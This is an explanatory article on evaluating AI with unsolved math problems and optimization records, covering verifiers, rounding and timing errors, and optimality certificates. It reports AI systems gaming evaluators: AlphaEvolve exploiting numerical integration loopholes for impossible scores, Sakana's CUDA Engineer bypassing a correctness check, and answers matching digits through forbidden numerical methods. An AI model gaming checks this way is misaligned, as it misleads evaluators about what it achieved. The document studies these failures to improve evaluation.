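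Epoch AI tests the verifiers on solved variants of the problems. For the Latin squares, this would mean submitting a known pair of order 10 to a version that asks for two squares. Such tests show that a verifier accepts familiar kinds of solution, but a solution to an open problem may look quite different. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems, the knot algorithm and one about a surface with many singularities, because it decided their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. A month earlier, it had noted that the surface verifier could not yet handle one of the methods described in the prompt.

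Epoch tests leading models around the time of their release. As of July, it ran each model four times on each problem, or 200 runs for the full set. In each run, the model could write up to a million tokens, use Python and a command line, and search the web. If a verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch adds it to its main chart.

Epoch sells access to the verifiers, and by July only OpenAI had bought it. OpenAI owns most of the original FrontierMath problems but not this benchmark. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it.

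Epoch gave three reasons for not asking for proofs in Lean instead. Some of the problems are hard to state in Lean. A Lean benchmark would also test skill at formalization, and nobody can predict how much formalization an unknown solution would need. Lean might also contain obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit, though independent proof checkers now reduce that risk. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a later benchmark that does use Lean, with 68 problems that call for a proof or disproof.

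### Counting the solved problems

Epoch retires a problem once someone has solved it, because later models could look up the solution. Epoch therefore doesn't give individual models percentage scores, and the benchmark can't rank them. It can only show which kinds of problems AI has begun to solve.

By mid-September 2026, AI had contributed to solutions of at least four problems that had appeared in the benchmark. Epoch removed two of these as not important enough. It removed the first in March, when it decided that no solution to the problem would be publishable in its own right. The second was a conjecture about hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published it in 2019 and had failed to prove it in several attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes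 the Math Paper* (2026) credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with guiding the model, using prompts they had developed on other problems. Epoch announced the result as the benchmark's first AI solution, but decided in July that the problem had never been notable enough to include.

The other two solutions raised questions about credit. In August, a team solved the M23 problem with help from AI. Epoch credited the humans because one team member said nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions.

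The same month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a *Hadamard matrix* of order 668, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. This was the smallest order for which no one knew whether such a matrix existed. Nechita (2026) remarks in *New Hadamard matrices* that the post on X "basically is the mathematical object". Anyone could verify the matrix by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer about a second. This check could not show how much of the work was Claude's and how much was that of Alpöge and his two human collaborators, though Epoch provisionally credited AI.

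In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve on its own. It applied the label to several problems, so the true total is probably higher than four.

### HorizonMath

Wang and colleagues first released HorizonMath in March 2026 and have revised it since. It has 113 problems. Ten have known solutions, so that evaluators can see how models do on similar problems that are certainly solvable. The benchmark has three modes of verification:

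- **Existence:** the solver must produce an object with certain properties, such as the three Latin squares.
- **Improvement:** the object must beat the best published one on some measure, such as area.
- **Closed form:** the solver must find an exact formula for a number that people can so far only calculate approximately.

One closed-form problem comes from a 2024 physics preprint, which contains an integral whose value is about 1.77425. The prompt gives the integral and no more than five significant figures of the value. GPT-5.4 Pro submitted the formula

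Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The verifier calculates the integral and the formula separately and accepts the answer if the two agree to 20 decimal digits. It asks for fewer digits if the reference value itself has fewer verified ones. In this case, the two agreed to 140 digits.

Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) and the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 agree to 25 significant figures but differ by slightly less than a trillionth. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a matching formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. They give a derivation for the formula above.

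In one attempt at each problem, GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved 13 of the 113 (11.5%), the best score of any model. Seven of the 13 were among the ten problems with known solutions, and six were among the 103 unsolved problems. The six new results were four closed forms and two improvements on published bounds, so the model found none of the objects needed to solve the existence problems. Experts checked all six results.

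GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model, had also solved three of the six problems. If its answers were public before OpenAI finished training GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model may have learned them from its training data instead of finding them itself. The other three problems, which Wang and colleagues had also rated harder, are better evidence of discovery.

### Right digits, forbidden methods

When a problem asks for a closed form of an integral, a model can match every digit of the reference value without discovering anything. The prompt gives the integral, so the model can submit a short program that calculates it numerically, which mathematicians could already do. A verifier that compares only digits would wrongly pass this submission.

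HorizonMath therefore forbids numerical integration, sums that approximate an infinite series, and constants chosen to fit the known digits. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reads each submission and rejects those that break the rules. It rejected one formula because it classified an extra term, π/104, as an arbitrary correction.

This compliance check has a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 of the 113 problems, or 9%. Another 50 of its answers matched numerically but used forbidden methods, so without the check it would have scored 53%.

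The check also adds judgement to an otherwise automatic procedure. Mathematicians have no agreed definition of a closed form, and the language model can misapply the one that HorizonMath uses. Wang and colleagues report that the model flagged every unacceptable answer, but it could also have rejected some good ones. It rejected 50 answers from one system, so even a small error rate could hide a discovery. Existence problems avoid this difficulty, because three orthogonal Latin squares are a valid solution however the solver found them.

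### Questions that no program can check

In 2025, Fan Nie, Ken Liu and colleagues introduced UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", a collection of unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most of the questions call for an explanation in words, so a program can't check the answers against a list of properties. Language models can screen the answers, but people with the right knowledge have to decide whether they are correct.

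Wang and colleagues consider UQ an unreliable measure of progress because some questions are ambiguous, its automatic screening is fragile, and it depends on volunteers. But UQ can include questions that HorizonMath has to leave out. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that even within mathematics, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and have no generator-verifier gap.

### What evaluators gain and lose

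An unsolved problem has no answer that could leak into a model's training data, at least until someone solves it. It also has no answer key that could contain errors, as the original FrontierMath's did. Unlike a perfect score on problems with known answers, a correct solution adds to human knowledge.

A problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it, as with many of the OEIS conjectures. The integral in HorizonMath had been in print for only about two years. Wang and colleagues had AI agents collect candidate problems from the literature and then had experts select from them, which was cheaper than commissioning problems from mathematicians. Epoch's requirement of ten years and two teams gives better but still rough evidence of difficulty. For the pilot, Epoch asked contributors how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of success. The contributors'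 estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because some of the problems may be unsolvable. Epoch AI estimates that this is very likely true of at least 10% of its problems, and probably of less than 40%. The required object may not exist, or it may be too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch removed one problem in September because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed.

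A model's failure on several problems is more informative than its failure on one. If each of five problems independently had a 40% chance of being unsolvable, the chance that all five were unsolvable would be only about 1%, so a model that failed on all five would almost certainly have missed at least one existing solution.

Even then, the model may have failed because it gave up. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on its pilot problems, the models sometimes recognized a problem as open and stopped trying. In HorizonMath, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 31,300 tokens when it failed on problems with known solutions, but only 19,900 when it failed on the problems rated hardest.

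A fixed list of problems at least lets readers count the failures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents 4,000 problems and announced solutions to 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI did not release data on the problems the agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell which kinds were too hard for them.

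AI companies' use of open problems as tests also has a downside for mathematicians. In September 2026, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in a letter that this could close lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October.

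## Records in optimization problems

In an optimization problem, any candidate that meets the constraints is a *feasible solution*, and a scoring function measures how good it is. A solution can therefore earn credit without being optimal, whereas a solver who almost finds three orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 gets none. An evaluator compares the solution's score with the best published value, and a system that beats this value has set a record.

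For example, suppose the task is to choose four whole numbers, starting with 0, so that no two pairs have the same difference and the largest number is as small as possible. The numbers 0, 1, 3 and 7 have the differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they are feasible and score 7. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 score 6, which is better. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 5 would score 5, but they are not feasible because the differences 1 and 4 each occur twice.

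HorizonMath contains a larger version of this problem, with seven rows of six numbers and 105 differences that must all be distinct. The best published solution has 112 as its largest number, so Wang and colleagues count the problem as solved only if a model finds one whose largest number is 111 or less. AtCoder's heuristic final uses the same kind of scoring, but entrants have to beat one another instead of a published value.

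### How AlphaEvolve searches

A simple way to look for a better solution is to make small changes to an existing one and keep those that improve its score. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied this idea to programs that generate solutions, with a language model making the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that searching over programs can help because many of the best mathematical objects have a short description in code, while most mediocre ones do not.

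Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced FunSearch's successor. FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Its main loop is roughly as follows:

```
database = [a simple starting program and its score]
until the budget runs out:
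    parents = choose programs from database, favouring high scores
    prompt  = task + expert advice + parents and their scores
    child   = language_model(prompt)    # a changed program
    score   = evaluator(child)          # run it and measure the result
    if child is valid and its score is good enough:
        add child and score to database
return the best solution found
```

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also keeps the database varied, because near-identical programs would give the model few new ideas to build on.

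A call to a language model takes far longer than scoring a typical candidate solution, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that searched for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and its score was that of the best solution it found. One call to the model could then lead to millions of candidates.

### What happened to AlphaEvolve's records

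The *kissing number* is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three. Mathematicians know its exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

In dimension 11, the record stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve reached 593 in 2025. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the record then rose to 604 on EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, download one another's best work and discuss it.

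AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The percentage reduction grows for larger matrices, which can be split into blocks and multiplied the same way. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying the new method at five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. A program can verify such a method by expanding it algebraically and checking 4,096 coefficients.

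A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) converted the method to one that still uses 48 multiplications but needs only rational coefficients, not complex ones. A method with 47 multiplications was already known, but it works only in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

The table gives these and other results. The autocorrelation problems concern the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to *n*. Its score is the set's size squared, divided by *n*. The old record used 128 numbers to cover every difference up to 6,166, for a score of 128²/6,166 = 2.6571.

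| Problem | Better score | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | Higher | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Multiplications for 4 × 4 complex matrices | Lower | 49 | 48 | 48, with rational coefficients |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.5028609 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626 |
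| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | No improvement on EinsteinArena by May 2026 |

Other teams have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The 67-problem study

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some of them already solved. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. On average, setting up a problem took at most a few hours. The researchers also described their failures, even on problems they had tried only briefly, which OpenAI did not do for its 4,000 problems.

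They concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but nobody had taken the time to look for. It struggled when small changes to a solution did not produce small, informative changes in the score. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new idea.

The system also exploited loopholes in the scoring. In one early experiment, it had to propose a function whose integral the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that made the estimate wrong and received an impossibly high score. To take a simple case, an evaluator that sampled sin²(π*x*) only at whole numbers, where it is zero, would estimate the area under it as zero, although its average height is 1/2. Georgiev and colleagues said that next time they would allow only step functions,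 which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals. A computer can find the area under such a function by adding up rectangles.

Other loopholes had the same cause. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, it can dip below zero between those points and still pass.

### Neglected records

Like many of the OEIS conjectures, some records have had little attention. Published tables of kissing numbers traditionally stop at dimension 48 and resume at 64, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026). In September 2026, Yang, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that their AI system, Qiushi Engine, had set records in 19 dimensions, including 49 to 55. By November, *Improved lower bounds* had raised the bounds in all of dimensions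 49 to 61.

By contrast, mathematicians have studied dimensions up to 9 intensely, and large improvements there are less likely, according to *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026). A new record in dimension 9 would therefore be much stronger evidence of a system's ability than one in dimension 50.

Counting records can also overstate the number of discoveries. The November bounds for all 13 dimensions depend on a single set of lines in dimension 48, and adding one line to the set improves every bound. Seven of Qiushi Engine's 19 records also came from enlarging one such set.

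Sometimes the value a system beats is not the best one known. Bianchi and colleagues credit EinsteinArena with 11 records, including a rise from AlphaEvolve's 0.92129 to 0.99490 on a problem related to the prime number theorem. But they also say they chose this problem partly because people had already found much better solutions than the AI systems had, so the improvement over AlphaEvolve does not by itself establish a new record.

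### How large is the margin?

HorizonMath accepts even the smallest improvement, but EinsteinArena requires a new leader to beat the old one by a minimum margin that varies by problem. This prevents an agent from taking first place through a trivial change or a rounding difference.

Qiushi Engine's margins ranged from one sphere in dimensions 25 and 27 to 8,736 in dimension 43. The largest percentage margin was about 1%, in dimension 39. In dimension 49, it added 16 spheres to more than 52 million.

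A percentage of the old score can be misleading, however, because there may be little room for improvement. When mathematicians have proved a limit on the best possible score, an evaluator can instead measure how much of the distance from the old record to that limit the new solution covers. In dimension 11, the kissing number cannot exceed 868. AlphaEvolve's extra sphere covered about 0.4% of the distance from 592 to 868, and the later record of 604 covered about 4%. For the second autocorrelation inequality, where the limit is 1, AlphaEvolve covered about 65% of the distance. These figures may understate progress, since the best possible value could be far below the proven limit.

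A large margin may also mean that the old record was weak enough for standard methods to beat. AlphaEvolve first raised the second autocorrelation record from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based optimization, a standard numerical technique. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961 by combining gradient-based methods with other techniques.

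Published scores need enough digits to show whether one solution beats another. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports a score of 2.636 for packing 26 circles into a square, slightly above AlphaEvolve's reported 2.635. But Bianchi and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's score as 2.635983085, which also rounds to 2.636, so three decimal places are too few to tell which solution is better.

### Rounding errors

When sphere centres have whole-number coordinates, whole-number arithmetic can prove without rounding that the spheres all touch a central sphere and don't overlap. In three dimensions, for example, 12 points have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each point is at a squared distance of 2 from the origin, and any two are at a squared distance of at least 2 from each other. Equal spheres centred on these points can therefore all touch a central sphere of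 the same size without overlapping. The same method works for 604 spheres in dimension 11, where a program has to check 182,106 pairs.

Searches usually work with floating-point numbers, which store about 16 significant digits. Suppose the centres of two spheres of radius 1 are 2 − 10⁻²⁰ apart. The spheres overlap slightly, but the computer stores the distance as exactly 2, so the verifier accepts an invalid arrangement.

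This problem arose in EinsteinArena with 594 spheres. One agent reduced the measured error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰, and Bianchi and colleagues had to upgrade the verifier to 80-digit arithmetic. Even this did not prove that 594 spheres fit, because a tiny overlap could remain. The agent then noticed that most of the products it used to compare pairs of spheres were very close to whole numbers. It adjusted the arrangement to make them exact, which allowed the verifier to confirm the solution without rounding.

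When a solution has no such pattern, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a small enough error guarantees a valid solution nearby. They can also round every step in the direction that makes the test stricter. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses this kind of rounding to prove a bound on how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size. It converts the numbers AlphaEvolve helped to find into fractions and replaces each logarithm with a fraction that makes the test stricter.

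Exact arithmetic does not help if its input is wrong. *NeuralCert* (2026) describes a program that first searches with floating-point numbers and then certifies the result exactly. In one early version, the first stage produced meaningless numbers and the second certified a bound for them. Nearly all the program's bugs were mismatches between the two stages that produced no warning and did not appear on small problems.

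### Timing errors

When the score is a program's running time, the evaluator also has to measure that time correctly. A graphics processor (GPU) usually runs separately from the main processor, which sends it a job and continues without waiting for it to finish. If sending the job takes 10 microseconds and the job itself takes 5 milliseconds, a timer that stops once the job is sent makes the program look about 500 times as fast as it is. The evaluator has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer.

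In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written GPU programs 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside engineers soon found that one program with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company had to repair the evaluation and revise its claims.

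Random variation can produce smaller false gains. Suppose a search tries 1,000 equally fast programs and each measurement has a random error of about 2%. The program with the best measured time will typically appear more than 6% faster than average. An evaluator can check for this by timing that program again, alternating it with the old program on the same machine.

### The model, the search and the people

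Evaluators can find out how much the language model contributed to a record by changing only the model in the system.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on the first autocorrelation inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem about point sets called Nikodym sets, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Model quality therefore seems to matter more on harder problems, while a large search can make up for a weak model on easier ones.

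Another test is to use the same computing power without a language model. After AlphaEvolve improved the first autocorrelation record, the mathematician Damek Davis tried a range of optimization methods but could not beat it. This is some evidence that the search programs AlphaEvolve wrote were better than standard ones, although other AI systems later improved the record slightly.

People also contributed a good deal. AlphaEvolve could not beat the difference-basis record until the researchers gave it code for a known mathematical construction. In one version of the Nikodym problem, it found much better solutions once they told it that a certain size was possible. In general, it did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

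*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules. Georgiev and colleagues report only a few hours of setup, perhaps because setup does not include what users learn from failed runs. On EinsteinArena, outsiders can't tell how much people helped, because the site does not require agents' creators or operators to identify themselves.

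### FrontierCS

A test that counts only new records gives zero both to a system that falls just short of every record and to one that produces nothing useful. *FrontierCS* (2025) avoids this by awarding partial credit on 156 open-ended problems in computer science. Experts designed the problems, many of which are harder variants of programming-contest tasks. Nobody knows the best possible solutions, but a program can score any feasible solution from 0 to 100.

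Such a score depends on how the evaluator sets the scale. If a delivery-route problem gives 0 to a simple method's 200-kilometre route and 100 to an expert's 120-kilometre route, a 140-kilometre route would score 75. If someone later found a 100-kilometre route, the evaluator would have to either cap its score at 100, hiding the improvement, or change the scale, lowering the older scores. A high score therefore means that a solution is good by the evaluator's standard, not that it is close to the best possible. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group aimed at research and development, came out in October 2026.

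## Why a valid solution can be checked but a best solution usually cannot

A verifier accepts a new record after inspecting one object, but the claim that nobody can beat the record is about every possible object, including those nobody has tried.

Sometimes it is easy to prove that no better solution exists. The numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 from the previous section have six differences. Six different positive whole numbers can't all be below 6, so no choice of four numbers can score better than 6. For most optimization problems, nobody has such a simple proof.

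### Seven rows of six numbers

HorizonMath's larger version of this problem has seven rows of six numbers, and mathematicians call it the search for a (7,5) *difference triangle set*. Each row starts with 0 and increases. All 105 differences must be distinct, so the largest number is at least 105. Shehadeh, Kingsford and Kschischang (2025) lowered the record from 113 to the current 112 in *New Difference Triangle Sets by an FPGA-Based Search Technique*. They programmed custom circuits to propose numbers at random, keep those that fitted and replace whole rows when the search got stuck.

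If someone submitted a set whose largest number was 111, a script could calculate the 105 differences and check for repeats in far less than a second. Proving that no such set exists requires ruling out every candidate. There are about 128 million ways to choose five numbers from 1 to 111 for a single row, and about 10⁵³ ways to choose seven such rows. A good search program can rule out huge groups of these at once. The circuits that found 112 do not try to rule out every candidate, so their failure to find 111 does not prove that 111 is impossible.

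### NP and coNP

Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning one that a verifier can check in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It is in *coNP* if every "no" has one. In both cases, the verifier must never accept a certificate for a wrong answer.

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip, or tour, through a set of cities. The question "Is there a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour. If the answer is no, a certificate has to rule out every tour, and there are about 60 quadrillion possible tours of just 20 cities.

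Some questions are in both classes. For example, the factorization 89 × 97 is a short certificate that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 88, because 89 and 97 are both prime.

Most complexity theorists conjecture that NP and coNP are different, but nobody has proved it. The travelling-salesman problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a computer can quickly translate any NP question into a question about tours. If every shortest tour had a short proof that it was the shortest, every "no" answer would have a short certificate too, made up of the shortest tour, which would be longer than 1,000 kilometres, and its proof. NP and coNP would then be the same, and the conjecture would be false.

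If the conjecture is true, no method can supply short certificates of optimality for every instance of an NP-hard problem, though many individual instances may still have them. The theory concerns how the length of certificates grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't predict how long a proof must be for the single case of seven rows and 111.

### Proving that nothing is better

*Linear programs* are optimization problems that always have short certificates. In a linear program, the score and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, which may be fractions. For example, suppose the task is to maximize 3*x* + 2*y* under these constraints:

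- *x* + *y* ≤ 4
- *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6
- *x* ≤ 3
- *x* and *y* are not negative.

The point *x* = 3, *y* = 1 satisfies all the constraints and scores 11. Doubling the first constraint gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and adding the third to this gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11, so no point can score more than 11.

The certificate is the set of multipliers 2, 0 and 1. Other multipliers can give weaker limits. For example, multiplying the first constraint by three shows only that the score is at most 12. The *duality theorem* guarantees that if a linear program has a best score, some set of multipliers gives a limit equal to that score.

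Mathematicians can use linear programs to prove limits on difference triangle sets. In the (7,5) case, the 35 gaps between neighbouring numbers are all distinct, so they add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + 35 = 630. The gaps in a row add up to its last number, so the seven last numbers average at least 90 and, because they are also distinct, the largest is at least 93. This is weaker than the simple limit of 105. *Improved LP Lower Bounds for Difference Triangle Sets* (Shearer, 1999) raised the limit to 108 by using a computer to combine many such inequalities in the best proportions.

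A newer inequality, from Ma and Yi (2026), in *An Almost-Covering Threshold for Golomb-Ruler Difference Packings*, raises it to 109. They do not work out this case, but the calculation is short:

1. Choose an angle θ. For each number *a* in a row, draw an arrow of length 1 at angle *a*θ, and add the six arrows together.
2. The squared length of the total is 6 plus twice the sum of cos(*d*θ) over the row's 15 differences *d*. A squared length can't be negative.
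3. Adding the seven rows gives 42 plus twice the sum of cos(*d*θ) over all 105 differences, which can't be negative either.
4. If no number exceeded 108, the differences would be all the numbers from 1 to 108 except three. For θ = 0.0414 radians, twice the sum of the cosines for all 108 numbers is about −48.14. Leaving out three of them can raise this by at most 6.
5. The total would then be at most 42 − 48.14 + 6 = −0.14, which is impossible.

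For 109, the same calculation gives a positive limit of about 1.4, so it rules nothing out.

| Largest number in a (7,5) set | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 104 or less | Impossible | There are 105 distinct differences |
| 105 | Impossible | With six numbers per row, the differences can't be exactly 1 to 105 |
| 106 or 107 | Impossible | Shearer's linear program |
| 108 | Impossible | Ma and Yi's inequality |
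| 109, 110 or 111 | Unknown | No published solution or proof of impossibility |
| 112 | Possible | Shehadeh and colleagues found a set |

Sometimes a solution meets the limit exactly. Shehadeh and colleagues also found a set with 15 rows of five numbers whose largest number is 151. It has 150 distinct differences. The ten differences in a row of five always add up to an even number, but the numbers from 1 to 150 add up to 11,325, which is odd, so the differences can't be exactly 1 to 150. This parity argument proves that 151 is the best possible, which the random search could not have done.

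### Branch and bound

Whole-number problems usually need more work, because the best fractional solution may be better than any whole-number one. Suppose *x* and *y* in the linear program must be whole numbers and the third constraint is *x* ≤ 2.5. The point (2, 1) scores 8. If fractions were allowed, the best score would be about 9.83, which doesn't rule out a whole-number point that scores 9.

*Branch and bound* settles this by splitting the problem. Either *x* is at least 3, which the third constraint rules out, or it is at most 2. In the second case, the linear program's best score is about 8.67, so a whole-number score can't exceed 8, and (2, 1) is optimal.

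The *optimality gap* is the difference between the best solution found and the best limit proved. In this example, it was 1 before the split and 0 afterwards. A solver that runs out of time can still report its gap, and no other solution can be better by more than that amount. For the (7,5) set, the gap is 3, or about 2.7% of the record. Larger problems may need millions of splits, and a complete certificate has to cover every branch.

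Mathematicians have used refined versions of this method to solve very large travelling-salesman problems, even though such problems are hard in general. They progressed from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 about half a century later, according to the University of Waterloo. The 85,900 "cities" are points from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, and the shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Anyone with the tour can confirm its length by adding 85,900 distances. But solving the problem, which included proving that no tour is shorter, took about 136 years of processor time, according to the university's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*.

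Few people could repeat such a computation just to check it. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) therefore provides a program and data that together certify the result. A reader who uses them has to trust the checking program, but not the much more complicated software that found the proof.

### Proofs of two petabytes

Many searches without a score to maximize also end in a claim that no solution exists. Mathematicians often translate these searches into *satisfiability* (SAT) problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If a SAT solver finds such a choice, anyone can check it. If it determines that none exists, it can write a log of steps that ends in a contradiction, with each step following from the formula and the earlier steps.

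For example, suppose we want to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* may be equal, has all its numbers in one colour. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Starting with 1 blue fails in the same way, so no such colouring exists.

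Marijn Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2018) shows that the largest possible range with five colours is 1 to 160. A list of 160 colours proves that 160 is possible. The proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, more than ten trillion times the size of the list at one byte per colour. Heule checked it with a formally verified program. Earlier, for a problem about Pythagorean triples, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that a valid two-colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes.

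These are the sizes of the proofs the solvers produced, and much shorter ones may exist. A SAT solver could in principle settle the question of 111 too, but nobody can say in advance how long it would run or how large the log would be.

### What a record or a plateau shows

If a benchmark publishes only a record, readers can see when a system has beaten it, but not how much room for improvement was left. Mathematicians often publish both a lower and an upper limit on the best possible value. The tables in *Bounds for constant-weight codes* give an interval for the largest possible size of each code, or a single value where the two limits meet. Mathematicians once knew only that the constant in *Sidon set density inside (4,5) sets* was between 0.500093 and 0.6, and they now know it is between 9/17 (about 0.529) and 4/7 (about 0.571). A better construction or example can move one end of such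 a range, but moving the other requires a proof about every case.

Without the second limit, a plateau at 112 on the (7,5) problem is as ambiguous as repeated failure to find the three Latin squares. Wang and colleagues put the (7,5) problem in the easiest of their three levels for unsolved problems, meaning they think it can probably be solved with known techniques or capabilities expected soon. Yet none of the nine systems they tested beat the record.

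Both mistakes are possible in the smaller case of five rows. A published claim put the optimum at 83, and other authors repeated it. Shearer then found a set whose largest number is 79, and his exhaustive search found nothing better. An evaluator who trusted the figure of 83 would have thought no improvement was possible, when the largest number could still be reduced by four. An evaluator who set a target of 78 would have failed every solver, and Shearer's linear program would not have revealed the mistake, because it rules out only 76 and below. Anyone can check Shearer's five rows in minutes, but the claim that 79 is optimal depends on his program having missed nothing.

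Solved problems can serve as a comparison, as they do in HorizonMath. If a system cannot reach 79 on the solved five-row problem, its failure to improve on seven rows is probably due to its own weakness rather than a mathematical limit. If it reaches 79 easily and repeatedly finds 112 on seven rows, that is stronger evidence that 112 is optimal, though not a proof. Evaluators can also ask for better lower bounds. A proof that 111 is impossible would itself be a discovery, and would show that the benchmark's task had no solution.

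### Is checking easier in general?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the conjecture that P and NP differ does not show that checking work is generally easier than doing it, though people often cite it as evidence of this. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the much weaker claim that when checking is easy, it is often easier than solving.

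His counterexample concerns programs that stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

In several replies, commenters object that this compares an easy case of writing with the hardest cases of checking. The writer can choose a simple program, while the checker must handle any program. A checker could instead require a proof that the program stops, and reject any submission whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. In another reply, a commenter suggests a cleaner example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that the result has exactly two prime factors without being given them. This also becomes easy to check once the writer supplies the factors.

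The replies show how much depends on certificates, but the general claim still fails because a solver can't always supply one, especially to show that something does not exist. One commenter argues that it is hard to tell whether software has a security flaw but usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone else has pointed out. Another answers that finding and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. Both are right, and their disagreement closely resembles the difference between finding a better solution and proving that none exists.

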